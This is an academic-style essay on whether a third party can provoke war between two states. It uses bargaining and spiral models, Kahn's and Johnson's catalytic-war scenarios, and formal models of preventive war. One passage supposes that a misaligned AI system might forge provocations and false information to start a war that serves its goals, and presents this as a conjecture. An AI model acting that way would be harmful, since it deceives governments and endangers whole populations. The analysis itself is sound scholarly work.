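# Can an Outsider Start a War? Bargaining Models, Conflict Spirals and the Limits of Engineered Provocation

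## War onset, provocation and the idea of an instigator

A catalytic war is a war between two powers that a third party, the instigator, deliberately brings about. The instigator has its own reasons for wanting the other two to fight, and it stages provocations, forges evidence or spreads false reports until they do, without joining in itself. Strategists took up the idea around 1960, when the main fear was that a small nuclear power would provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Writers on cyber operations and artificial intelligence (AI) have since revived it.

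Whether such a scheme could work depends on why states go to war. Scholars of conflict have two main accounts. In the bargaining model, states fight because they cannot find a peaceful deal or cannot trust one. In the spiral model, they fight because they fear each other. Most of the evidence for either account comes from wars and crises that no outsider arranged, but it is still relevant because an instigator would have to rely on how governments ordinarily react to incidents, threats and alarms.

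### War, dispute, crisis and trigger

The usual definition of interstate war comes from the Correlates of War Project, a catalogue of wars since 1816 that J. David Singer and Melvin Small began. Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War* defines an interstate war as sustained combat between the regular armed forces of two or more states, with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths. The project later specified that the deaths must fall within twelve months. Singer and Small counted only military deaths, and they treated a state as a participant if it lost 100 people or put 1,000 armed personnel into active combat.

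The threshold of 1,000 battle deaths is a convention. *A deeper look at interstate war data* offers a rival list with a threshold of 500 and reports correcting many coding errors in the older one. Sustained combat is a harder condition for an instigator to meet. Singer and Small used it to separate war from one-sided killing, such as the massacre of prisoners. A staged attack that kills 2,000 soldiers is therefore not yet a war, because the victims' government has to retaliate and the government it blames has to fight on.

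A militarized dispute is a recorded case in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. A threat alone is enough, whether or not war follows. Each act within a dispute is a militarized event. *Rationale for the Militarized Interstate Event (MIE) Data* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) describes a catalogue of these events from 1816 to 2014, under coding rules that go back to Jones, Bremer and Singer (1996).

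A crisis is a period in which at least one government believes that war has become much more likely and that it has little time to decide what to do. Because this definition depends on leaders' beliefs rather than a death toll, historians can disagree about when a crisis began. A provocation is an act that gives a government a grievance or an excuse for using force. The government's rival may have committed the act, or someone else may have committed it and made it look like the rival's work.

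The trigger of a war is the event that immediately precedes it, as distinct from the conditions that made the war possible. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, an article on how nuclear war might begin, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) wrote that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." An accident, or somebody's mischief, can prompt a decision, but a government still has to make it. An instigator can therefore supply only the trigger, unless it can also control how the government decides.

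### Two accounts of why states fight

In the bargaining model, two states that dispute a territory can divide it roughly according to their relative strength, or they can fight and divide what is left. Because fighting destroys lives and wealth, both would normally prefer some division to war (the set of such divisions is the bargaining range), so the puzzle is why they ever fight. Christopher Blattman, a professor at the University of Chicago, gives two strategic reasons in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy. The first is private information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve, meaning its willingness to bear the losses of fighting, better than its rival does, and neither can take the other's word because both have reason to bluff. The second is a commitment problem. A deal that suits both sides today fails because one of them is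 growing stronger and cannot credibly promise not to demand more later, so the declining side may prefer to fight now. Blattman adds unaccountable rulers, ideology and bias, all of which lead governments to overlook the losses of war or to accept them.

The spiral model does not require disputed territory. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) sets out a version with two states, each of which is either an ordinary state, which prefers peace as long as the other is peaceful, or an aggressor, which attacks whatever happens. Neither state knows which kind it faces. If an ordinary state thinks the other is likely enough to be an aggressor, it acts aggressively for its own safety, and the other, expecting this, does the same. Two ordinary states can therefore end up in a conflict that neither wanted. The underlying problem is the security dilemma, in which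 steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. In the 1970s, the political scientist Robert Jervis described how this dilemma can grow into a conflict spiral, with each side reading the other's fearful reaction as hostility and reacting in kind.

In the bargaining model, the obstacle to peace is that the parties cannot find or trust a deal, while in the spiral model it is fear between parties who would both rather be at peace. Suppose an instigator forges a document that makes State B look stronger and readier to fight than it is. In the bargaining model, State A may respond by offering B more, which makes war less likely. In the spiral model, the same forgery may frighten A into mobilizing. Saying that a deception would "raise tensions" is therefore not enough, because some deceptions would make a settlement easier.

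### Catalytic war, from Kahn to Johnson

Herman Kahn was a nuclear strategist whose Princeton lectures of 1959 became *On Thermonuclear War*, a book that sold 30,000 copies and, as Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, recalls, caused a sensation. In an essay on the hazards of the arms race, Kahn (1960) listed five ways in which a nuclear war could start:

- accident, including false alarms and unauthorized acts
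- a game of chicken in which each side commits itself to standing firm and neither gives way
- calculation, which took in preventive war (to stop a rival's expected rise) and preemptive war (to forestall an attack that seems imminent)
- escalation from a smaller crisis
- catalytic war, the work of an "ambitious" or a "desperate" third nation

Kahn ordered the five roughly by his own estimate of their probability, without data, and thought catalytic war the least likely. He did not think any of them likely. He put accidental war first only because the others seemed even less probable, and he admitted that nobody could realistically estimate its probability.

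Kahn (1962) argued in *Some Problems in the Near Future* that the spread of nuclear weapons would let many nations aggravate an existing crisis, or even touch off a war between two other powers, for their own purposes. He imagined a country that loses two cities to missiles from submarines of unknown nationality and has to decide how to react. If the country had an obvious enemy to suspect, the attack would be safer for whoever really launched it. Aggravating a crisis requires much less of the instigator than starting a war between two states at peace, so evidence that someone has made a crisis worse is not evidence that anyone could start such a war.

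Kahn also distinguished catalytic war from what he called "arranged accidents", in which a large power stages or fakes a missile launch by a small one to justify an ultimatum or a reprisal against it. The large power is a party to the dispute and has already decided to use force, so it needs the deception only to persuade onlookers, whereas an instigator of catalytic war has to persuade a government that is still undecided.

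*A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) discussed the idea in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Schelling had already identified its weakness when he complained that, with accidental war generally, it is easy to imagine the accident but hard to trace how it leads to war. He found novelists more explicit about this than analysts, but suspected that the escalation in Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* was too easy: the Albanians bomb Naples, a bomb of unknown origin falls on Tel Aviv, the Americans and British make gestures at Cairo, Cairo bombs Washington, and the Americans retaliate against Russia.

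By the end of the Cold War no catalytic nuclear war had occurred, and many had come to regard the idea as unworkable. Johnson (2021) tries to revive it in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*. He argues that an instigator no longer needs its own nuclear weapon, because it can manipulate the information that nuclear-armed states use to judge each other. In a shorter version published by the Modern War Institute, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, he points to three changes: the volume of data that now reaches commanders, the growing automation of nuclear command systems, and the ease of making convincing fakes.

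Johnson illustrates the argument with fictional scenarios. In one, a non-state group runs a cyber operation against two rival states so that each blames the other. The first state strikes preemptively because it believes an attack is coming, and the second sees the strike as unprovoked aggression. In another, a state hires hackers to make a deepfake (a fabricated but realistic video) of State B's commanders planning a first strike on State C, then leaks it into C's intelligence systems. In a third, somebody floods social media with false satellite images of mobile missile launchers on the move. Johnson concedes that this plot could fail, because the target might detect the forgery or the accused state might reassure it through private channels. The scenarios show how a forgery could conceivably lead to war, but not how likely each step is.

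Johnson also made the argument in a book, *AI and the Bomb*. *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review from the Arms Control Association, called it the most important book on preventing nuclear war in recent years. This praise is a sign of how seriously specialists now take the worry, but it adds no evidence for the scenarios.

In all of them, AI is a tool and the instigator is human. The instigator could also be a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might plant provocations and false information to bring two states to war because the war would serve its goals. This is a conjecture. Johnson's argument lends it some support, since a capable system might be able to forge whatever a hired hacker could, but gives no reason to think the system could foresee what the two governments would do next.

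### Three questions to ask of any instigation claim

It is hard to assess a claim that an outsider could start a particular war, or did start one, without knowing which belief has to change, whose belief it is, and how long the changed belief has to survive checking.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms help distinguish the beliefs an instigator might try to create. They use "mistrust" for uncertainty about an adversary's preferences or capabilities, "misperception" for imperfect observation of what the adversary did, and "misunderstanding" for uncertainty about what the adversary has perceived or how far it now trusts you. A faked video of generals planning a war increases mistrust, while a false-flag cyberattack produces misperception. Johnson's first scenario also requires misunderstanding, because the second state must not realize that its rival thinks it has been attacked. Otherwise, it would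 not mistake the reprisal for unprovoked aggression. Each additional false belief the instigator must create is another point at which the plan can fail.

If decisions cause wars, the beliefs that matter most are those of the people who can order the use of force. Newspaper readers and junior analysts matter only to the extent that they influence them. Because a war requires sustained combat by both sides, the instigator has to consider both governments, unless one government's attack is severe enough to determine how the other responds.

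**How long must the deception last?** Schelling found it hard to imagine mischief drawing anyone into full-scale war without "the urgency of getting in quick". A government that loses nothing by striking an hour later can wait for better evidence, and forces that can survive a surprise attack remove much of the urgency. He also suggested that after possible mischief by a third party, Washington and Moscow could reassure each other that neither was treating the event as an attack. Conventional conflicts usually allow more time because armies have to mobilize and move, and Kahn counted these delays as built-in safety features. A lie that starts a conventional war may have to remain believable for days or weeks.

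Kahn offered a serious counterargument. A government that receives an ambiguous warning may take precautions while it checks. Its rival sees these precautions, mistakes them for preparations to attack, and takes some of its own. By the time the first government discovers that the warning was false, it has real grounds for alarm. On this view, the lie only has to be believed until the first visible reaction. The strength of the argument depends heavily on how often governments let such a chain continue rather than stop to question it, which is an empirical matter.

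Johnson gives one near-example of an instigated war. In 2016 a site called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter with a thinly veiled threat, reminding Israel that Pakistan is also a nuclear power. Israel's Ministry of Defense then exposed the report as fiction. In Johnson's account, the report led to nothing more than Asif's public message, so the episode is good evidence that crude fakes can reach a minister but poor evidence that they can lead to military action. Johnson also offers no evidence that the site was trying to start a war.

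### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can show that a particular false belief would be enough to cause war among governments that reason as the model assumes, but not that real governments reason that way. Case histories can recover what leaders knew and when they knew it, though scholars write far more of them about wars than about crises that ended without one. Blattman compares this to doctors who see only the critically ill and forget what health looks like; he notes that Europe got through a British-French standoff in Sudan in 1898, Austria's seizure of Bosnia in 1908 and two Balkan wars without a general war. Statistical studies include peaceful disputes and can show which conditions tend to accompany war, but nobody can rerun a dispute without its trigger to see whether war would have come anyway. In an experiment, researchers can change one piece of information and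 measure the effect, but the participants are usually not heads of government and risk very little. Wargames add a sequence of moves and an opponent who responds, but they are repeated only a few times and the players know that nobody will die. Forecasting records show how well people or machines predict real political events. An instigator would need that skill, but would also have to steer a government's behaviour from outside while staying hidden.

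## Bargaining models and false beliefs about power and resolve

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, gave the bargaining model its standard form and argued that many familiar explanations of war do not show why the two sides fail to settle. No world government stops states from fighting, and a government may well expect to gain more from a war than it loses, but neither fact explains why the two sides cannot find a deal they both prefer to war. Fearon found two explanations convincing, private information and commitment problems. Commitment problems arise when power is shifting or when striking first brings an advantage. A lie about power or resolve works through private information.

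### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 in total. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A cA and B cB, in the same units as the territory. On average, war therefore gives A p − cA and gives B 1 − p − cB. A prefers peace if its share is larger than p − cA. B prefers peace if the remainder is larger than 1 − p − cB, which means A's share is smaller than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer any share for A between p − cA and p + cB to war. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war.

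For example, suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.3, so A will not accept less than 0.5 and B will not let A have more than 0.7. They can settle anywhere in between.

Fearon's proof assumes that there is one true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it, that neither government likes gambling for its own sake, and that the states can divide the disputed good finely enough. He considered the last assumption the most open to challenge, since two princes cannot each have the throne of Spain. But he pointed out that states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. He suspected that when an issue is indivisible, the cause is usually domestic politics.

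The costs of war in the model are relative to the stakes, so two states that would gain little by beating each other have high costs even if few soldiers would die.

### False beliefs about strength

Now suppose the two governments disagree about A's chance of winning. If A estimates it at pA and B at pB, A demands at least pA − cA and B concedes at most pB + cB. No deal is possible if the disagreement, pA − pB, is greater than the total costs of war, cA + cB. The table keeps the costs at 0.1 each, so the threshold is 0.2.

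| Situation | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | A's minimum share | B's maximum concession | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | Yes |
| A is somewhat overconfident | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | Yes, barely |
| A is very overconfident | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.70 | No |
| Both overrate A | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.95 | Yes |
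| A is pessimistic | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Yes, easily |
| Each overrates itself | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.58 | No |

A lie that both governments believe changes the terms of a deal but does not prevent one. B loses territory in the negotiations, but the range of deals that both governments prefer to war stays as wide as before. A lie that makes A pessimistic doubles that range. Two small lies, one to each government, can have the same effect as one large lie, but only if they mislead the governments in opposite directions and the governments don't discover this by comparing what they know.

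The size of the lie needed depends on what the governments already believe. If A already puts its chance of winning at 0.78, a further push of 0.03 is enough. If it starts from 0.6, the lie has to move its estimate by more than 0.2. The size also depends on the costs of war. With costs of 0.02 each, a disagreement of 0.05 about the odds rules out a deal. But if each side thinks war would cost it more than half the value of the prize, no disagreement about the odds can rule out a deal, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Governments that both expected a war to become nuclear would presumably put its costs that high, so false confidence about victory is unlikely to cause such a war.

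Fearon's example of disagreement about strength is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. This disagreement arose without an instigator. Japan had much better intelligence about the opposing forces, and it knew what a decade of reform had done for its army. Russia made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria because it believed that Japan would not dare to attack. Taken at face value, the two estimates of Japan's chances differed by almost 0.5, so a deal would have required the two sides' combined costs of war to be worth nearly half of what they were disputing.

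### False beliefs about resolve

Governments can agree about who would win and still go to war if one of them misjudges how willing the other is to fight. In this example, p is still 0.6 and A's cost is still 0.1, but A does not know whether B is tough, with a cost of 0.05, or soft, with a cost of 0.35. A tough B will let A have up to 0.65 of the territory, and a soft B up to 0.95. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

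If A demands 0.65, both types of B accept. If it demands 0.95, a soft B accepts but a tough B fights, and war gives A 0.5 on average. If A believes B is tough with probability t, the larger demand is worth 0.95(1 − t) + 0.5t, or 0.95 − 0.45t, to A. This is more than the safe 0.65 only if t is below two thirds. Scholars call A's choice the risk-return trade-off because the larger demand offers better terms but risks war.

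A lie changes A's demand only if it moves A's estimate of t across the threshold. Suppose an instigator forges evidence that B is losing its nerve. If the forgery lowers A's estimate from 0.95 to 0.75, A's demand does not change. If it lowers the estimate from 0.70 to 0.60, A moves from the safe demand to the gamble. Even then, war follows only if B really is tough. A soft B gives in, and A gets a better deal. To be reasonably confident of a war, the instigator would have to know both A's estimate of B's resolve and B's actual resolve. Evidence that B is tougher than A thought only makes A more careful. The threshold also depends on A's losses from war. If these were 0.4 rather than 0.1, A would gamble only if it put the chance of a tough B below 0.4.

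The threshold is this sharp because B has only two possible costs in the example. If A thinks B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0.05 to 0.35, its best demand is 0.725, which carries a one-in-four risk of war. A lie that makes every possible cost look 0.05 higher raises the demand to 0.75 and the true risk to one in three. With this kind of uncertainty, a small lie has a small effect rather than none, and most of the risk exists without the lie.

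### Why governments cannot simply tell each other the truth

In all these examples, an honest exchange would prevent the war. Fearon asks why German leaders in 1914 did not simply ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. He answers that each government wants to avoid war but also wants good terms, which gives it a reason to exaggerate. If A made a smaller demand whenever B announced that it was ready to fight, a soft B would make the same announcement as a tough one. A would then learn nothing from the announcement and have no reason to change its demand.

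The crisis of July 1914 fits this pattern in several respects. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Such warnings had little effect in Berlin, where State Secretary Jagow had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg hid how firmly Germany supported Austria, to keep Germany from looking like the aggressor. For the same reason he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and the British foreign secretary may not have realized until 29 July that he needed to give a stronger warning. The example is weaker evidence if Germany wanted a general war anyway, as one important school of historians maintains.

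A state can make its words more credible by doing something a less resolved state would not want to do. Fearon lists building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad, and making public commitments that would be politically damaging to break. When these signals convey information, it is often because they carry a real risk of war. A mobilization that proves B's resolve may also make it harder for B to back down.

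Costless demands may still convey some information about resolve. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, analyses a model similar to Fearon's, except that both sides share the gains from avoiding war. There, a higher demand makes a state look more willing to fight for a good outcome. Fearon's model gives all the gains to the side that makes the demand, so his pessimism about talk depends partly on this assumption.

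Distrust between rivals can both help and hinder an instigator. If a forgery persuades A that B is soft, B cannot easily correct the mistake, because a soft B would also insist that it was tough. But the same distrust means that A would probably discount a faked public threat from B as much as a real one. A forged internal document that looks stolen might be more convincing, since B would not appear to have meant A to see it, although intelligence services have their own reasons to suspect such documents.

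### Whether a planted belief survives the rival's response

In a real crisis, A would also see how B reacts to its actions, and might learn that its belief was wrong. Political scientists have argued about this in their work on mutual optimism, the idea that wars begin because both sides expect to do well. The historian Geoffrey Blainey made the idea famous.

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, illustrate their objection with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. The higher number wins, but they play only if both agree to, and each then pays a small fee. Suppose each plans to agree with a 4, 5 or 6. If Alice has a 4, she can at best tie, because Bob agrees only if he has at least a 4, so she should decline. Bob should decline with a 4 for the same reason. Once both decline with a 4, the same reasoning rules out agreeing with a 5. That leaves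 only a 6, and two players who agree with a 6 are certain to tie and lose the fee, so neither should ever agree to play.

Applied to war, the argument is that a rival's readiness to fight is evidence of its strength. Fey and Ramsay prove that rational states with different private information will not fight out of mutual optimism if they started from the same beliefs, both know when war is about to happen, and either can choose a settlement instead. The result still holds if the states ignore some bad news or miss some of what is happening. If real crises worked like this, a planted belief would rarely last long enough to cause a war.

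Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that Fey and Ramsay's proof relies on a model in which a government that wants to negotiate can impose a settlement on a rival that would rather fight. Slantchev and Tarar give an example in which war is worth 0.25 to each side and the settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. The side with 0.2 would do better to attack, but the rules of the game do not let it. In a real crisis, a state that wants peace has to offer terms that its rival prefers to war.

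Slantchev and Tarar then return to the standard model, in which a state that is content with the present division makes a single offer to a rival that is not. If the contented state thinks its rival is probably weak, it makes a small offer, which a strong rival refuses and then fights. War occurs only when both sides are optimistic in this sense, and always occurs when they are. Fey and Ramsay object that the refusal reveals the rival's strength, so the contented state would then use a "hotline" to offer more. Slantchev and Tarar answer that if the contented state could always prevent an attack by calling again, it would never need to offer anything worth having. They also show that one refusal may not remove the optimism. In their example, war costs each side 0.1 and the rival's chance of winning is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. If the contented state gives the middle value a probability of one third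 and the highest a probability below 0.4, it begins with the smallest offer. A refusal rules out the weakest type, but given another chance, the contented state would still offer too little to satisfy the strongest.

The main reason they disagree is bluffing. In the dice game, nobody with a low roll gains by pretending to want to play. In a crisis, a weak state may pretend to be ready to fight in the hope of winning concessions, so its apparent readiness is weaker evidence of its strength. The account that includes bluffing seems to me to describe interstate crises better, but an opponent can still infer something from a state's readiness to fight.

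How much A learns from B's response depends on how often weak states bluff. In the first example, A's true chance of winning is 0.6, and no deal is possible once A's estimate passes 0.8. Suppose that an instigator makes A 90 per cent sure that B's air defences are broken, which would raise A's chance to 0.85 if it were true. A's overall estimate rises to about 0.83, which rules out a deal. A makes its demand, and B refuses because its defences are fine. If a B with broken defences would refuse only one time in five, the refusal lowers A's confidence in the story to 64 per cent and its estimate to 0.76, so a deal is possible again. If a B with broken defences would refuse four times in five, A's estimate falls only to 0.82, and a deal is still impossible. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same lie can be more effective against a rival that often bluffs when it is weak.

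How much A can learn from B's refusal also depends on what the lie is about. B knows the state of its own air defences, so its refusal is good evidence about them. If the instigator persuades A that a third country has secretly promised to help A, B's refusal is much less informative, because A would expect B not to know about the promise, though A could ask the third country.

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, argue that where either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war. Part of their disagreement with Slantchev and Tarar is about definitions, since Slantchev and Tarar count a state as optimistic whenever its beliefs lead it to make the risky offer. The definition would matter less to an instigator than whether A keeps its false belief after B has refused.

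### Whether any negotiating procedure can guarantee peace

The examples above fix who makes the offers and how many there are, and changing these rules can change the result. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, therefore look for conclusions that hold under every procedure. They use the revelation principle, a theorem that lets them replace any negotiation with a simple one in which each state reports its private information and has no reason to lie. If no such simple negotiation can guarantee peace, no procedure can. Their only important restriction is that a state can always reject a settlement and fight.

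If the states know the odds of victory and are uncertain only about each other's costs, some procedure can guarantee peace. For example, an arbitrator could propose giving each state a share equal to its chance of winning. In the resolve example, A would get 0.6 and B 0.4. A expects 0.5 from war, a tough B expects 0.35 and a soft B expects 0.05, so all of them accept. But a tough B gets no more than a soft one. Fey and Ramsay show that a more resolved state can expect to do better than a less resolved one only if there is some risk of war. A state that hopes to profit from its resolve, or from its rival's lack of it, may therefore refuse arbitration. In the example, A can get 0.65 rather than 0.6, without any risk, by demanding it.

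Private information about strength is a harder problem. Egypt and Syria knew in 1973 that Israel would fight if they attacked, but not how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts. Fey and Ramsay compare two estimates of state A's chance of winning a war against state B, one made by the strongest possible A and the other by the strongest possible B. If these estimates differ by more than the total costs of war, no procedure can guarantee peace without outside help, such as a subsidy from a third country. Suppose the strongest possible A would put its chance at 0.75, and the strongest possible B would put A's chance at 0.45. The gap is 0.3, so if total costs are 0.2, some risk of war remains however the two sides negotiate. If total costs are above 0.3, this obstacle disappears.

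This gives an instigator a reason to prefer lies about strength, because good diplomacy cannot always remove the danger these lies create. The theorem does not establish how large that danger is, though, and it may be tiny. The theorem also assumes that the states begin with a shared and accurate view of how likely each level of strength is, but a successful forgery would distort one state's view.

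### How close real disputes are to the threshold

Researchers cannot tell from these models how often governments are so close to the threshold for war that a plausible lie would push them over it. They would need both sides' estimates of their odds of winning, and their expected losses as a fraction of the value of what they were disputing. Governments seldom write down such numbers. The Japanese estimate of 1904 is an exception, but it comes from a crisis that ended in war.

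Fearon also deliberately leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while others suffer the losses, although he thinks they are very important in practice. Such a leader loses little by fighting, so a smaller false belief would be enough to start a war. Officials who habitually overrate their own side, a tendency researchers have tried to measure in surveys, would also begin closer to the threshold. Yet if many governments were within a few percentage points of it, ordinary intelligence mistakes would regularly push them over it without any instigator. How often real crises end without war despite such mistakes is therefore some guide to how large a false belief a deliberate lie would have to create.

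## Bargaining models of preventive and preemptive war

A commitment problem can lead two governments to fight even when they agree about who would win a war today and know each other's resolve. An instigator could therefore try to persuade one government that its rival will soon be much stronger, or that whoever strikes first will win, without needing to make the two disagree about their present strength.

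### Promises that nobody can enforce

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that explanations based on private information give an odd account of some wars. In the standard models, a state that learns exactly what its rival would accept always prefers to concede it, because fighting would leave it worse off. Yet Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demands in the East that he could not "see any way of accommodating him". Powell accepts that uncertainty mattered throughout the 1930s, but he thinks Britain and Germany would have fought even if each had fully understood the other.

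He also rejects the idea that an indivisible prize can leave two states with no deal they both prefer to war. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning a throne by force, the two sides could draw lots with the same odds and avoid the war. But the loser of the draw would still have its army and could fight anyway, so this is a commitment problem too.

In Powell's general result, state B is weak now but will be stronger later. To keep the peace, B has to give A at least as much as A could get by fighting now. B can hand over the whole prize today, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less in future than it could then get by fighting. If power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides would together save by avoiding war, no credible offer is good enough, and A attacks.

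### A two-period condition for preventive war

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. A would win a war today with probability p, but its chance tomorrow is only p − D. A war today settles both periods and costs A cA in each, so on average it gives A 2(p − cA). If A waits, B can concede everything today, which is worth 1 to A. Tomorrow, B will press A down to what A could get by fighting then, p − D − cA. A therefore attacks if

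2(p − cA) > 1 + p − D − cA, which simplifies to p + D − cA > 1.

With p = 0.7 and cA = 0.1, war is worth 0.6 to A in each period. B can add at most 0.4 to that today, so A fights if it expects to lose more than 0.4 tomorrow, as it would with a shift of 0.5 but not 0.3.

When the shift is 0.5, both sides would still prefer some lasting deals to war. If B's costs are also 0.1 per period, a share of 0.7 for A in both periods would give A a total of 1.4, compared with 1.2 from war, and B 0.6, compared with 0.4. But both sides know that B could force A down to 0.1 in the second period.

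Fearon stresses that the declining state in such a model attacks to avoid the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects its rival to invade. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans, and a Russian promise of restraint would have been worthless once Russia had the power to ignore it. Fearon thinks this fear made these leaders more willing to risk war but did not produce the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would give way over Serbia.

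The threshold of 0.4 also depends on how long the future is and who can dictate terms in it. In the derivation, B takes everything above A's war value tomorrow. If A could still dictate terms then, it would push B down to B's war value and have less reason to attack today. The table gives the shift above which A attacks, using the same p and costs and assuming that a war today settles every later period.

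| Periods after the shift | Threshold if B dictates terms afterwards | Threshold if A dictates terms afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If A dictates terms and two periods follow, a single drop of 0.5 in A's chances of winning leads to war, but two successive drops of 0.25 do not, because B can buy A off one stage at a time.

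These figures all assume that war settles the dispute for good, which real preventive attacks may not do. The United States and Israel struck Iran in 2025 (Chatham House, *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force*, 2026) and again on 28 February 2026, when they hit its leaders and its missile and nuclear programmes (D'Alessandra, *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, 2026). *Neither preemptive nor legal*, from the New Zealand Institute of International Affairs, reports that Israel called the 2026 strikes "preventive" and that they came two days after American and Iranian negotiators had agreed to keep talking. A government's public label is weak evidence of its motives, but the episode shows that ongoing talks do not always prevent such an attack.

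### When a concession makes the rival stronger

A deal can itself shift power. *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal models (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), gives an example in which territory brings military strength. In one version, B holds 0.1 of the territory and A holds the rest. B's chance of winning a war is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share, or 0.54, and war costs each side 0.1, so B could get 0.44 by fighting now. But if A gave it 0.44, B's chance of winning would rise to about 0.68, and B would gain by taking the land and then attacking. B would keep the peace only with a share of at least about 0.67. A can get 0.36 by fighting now, so it will let B have no more than 0.64, and war follows.

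A and B can still avoid war if B can at least promise to stay peaceful until the next transfer of land. A then hands over the land in small pieces, each just large enough to keep B from fighting. This fails when a single piece, such as a mountain pass or the Golan Heights, greatly affects who would win a war. A forged military assessment that exaggerated the importance of one such place might therefore block an otherwise possible settlement.

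Powell describes another reason for attacking early, the expense of deterring a rival indefinitely. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying far enough ahead of the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. If it did, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether they had a duty to start the war at the best available moment. Although Eisenhower had set out this argument for preventive war, he decided against attacking.

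### Fabricating a window of vulnerability

A window of vulnerability is a period in which a state expects to be exposed to attack or coercion. An instigator who wanted a preventive war could invent such a window, for example by forging plans for a weapon that would soon cripple A's forces. In the two-period example, A would have to expect its chance of winning to fall by more than 0.4, so vague evidence that B was modernizing its army would not be enough.

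A would seldom be certain that a forged document was genuine. Suppose the document describes a shift of 0.5, and A thinks it is genuine with probability q. If B concedes everything today, waiting is worth 1.6 − 0.5q to A and war is worth 1.2, so A attacks only if q is above 0.8. But an innocent B has no reason to concede everything unless it knows what A fears. If B keeps offering an ordinary share of 0.7, waiting is worth 1.3 − 0.5q, and A attacks if q is above 0.2. The forgery is therefore much more dangerous if A keeps its suspicions to itself. Voicing them might lead B to make large concessions, but it would also give B time to prepare.

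The obvious objection is that A has less drastic options than war. It could ask for inspections. Suppose A is 90 per cent sure that B has a secret weapons programme, and inspectors would find such a programme four times in five. If they find nothing, A's confidence should fall to 64 per cent, which is too low for war if B is also willing to concede everything. A could also wait. Because the danger lies in the future, it loses little by postponing its decision until shortly before B is due to become stronger. A forger can make that date seem close, but a weapon that is nearly ready should leave more traces for A's intelligence services to look for. B could also reassure A by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon points to the European custom of compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

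These remedies work less well when B has to prove that it has no weapon. B cannot surrender what it does not have, and if inspectors find nothing, B may be unarmed or may have hidden its weapon well. If inspectors would find a hidden programme only half the time, an empty search lowers A's confidence that one exists from 90 to 82 per cent, and A still attacks. An unarmed B may also refuse inspections. Baliga and Sjöström note that openness about weapons can be a military disadvantage, and that a state may deter its enemies by leaving them unsure whether it is armed.

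An instigator's most useful lie would therefore be about something small and easily hidden that could quickly change the balance of power. A nuclear or biological weapon fits this description much better than a naval fleet.

### Hidden arming and the invasion of Iraq

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) shows how a rational government can attack an innocent one even when no one has forged evidence. In its model, power shifts only if the weaker state chooses to arm, and its rival may not be able to see that choice. If arming is fully visible and the rival would rather fight than allow it, the threat of attack deters the weaker state and keeps the peace. If arming can be hidden, the weaker state may try to finish arming before its rival finds out, and the rival may attack on inconclusive evidence.

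A simplified version with invented numbers shows why some of the victims are innocent. In the two-period example, with A's share today fixed at 0.7, B can now choose whether to spend 0.4 on a secret programme that would reduce A's chances tomorrow by 0.5. If A never attacked, B would arm. If B always armed, A would always attack, but then B would be wasting its money and would stop arming, which would remove A's reason to attack. In the only stable outcome, both act unpredictably, with B arming one time in five and A attacking one time in five. Because A cannot tell whether B has armed, four fifths of its attacks hit a B that has not armed.

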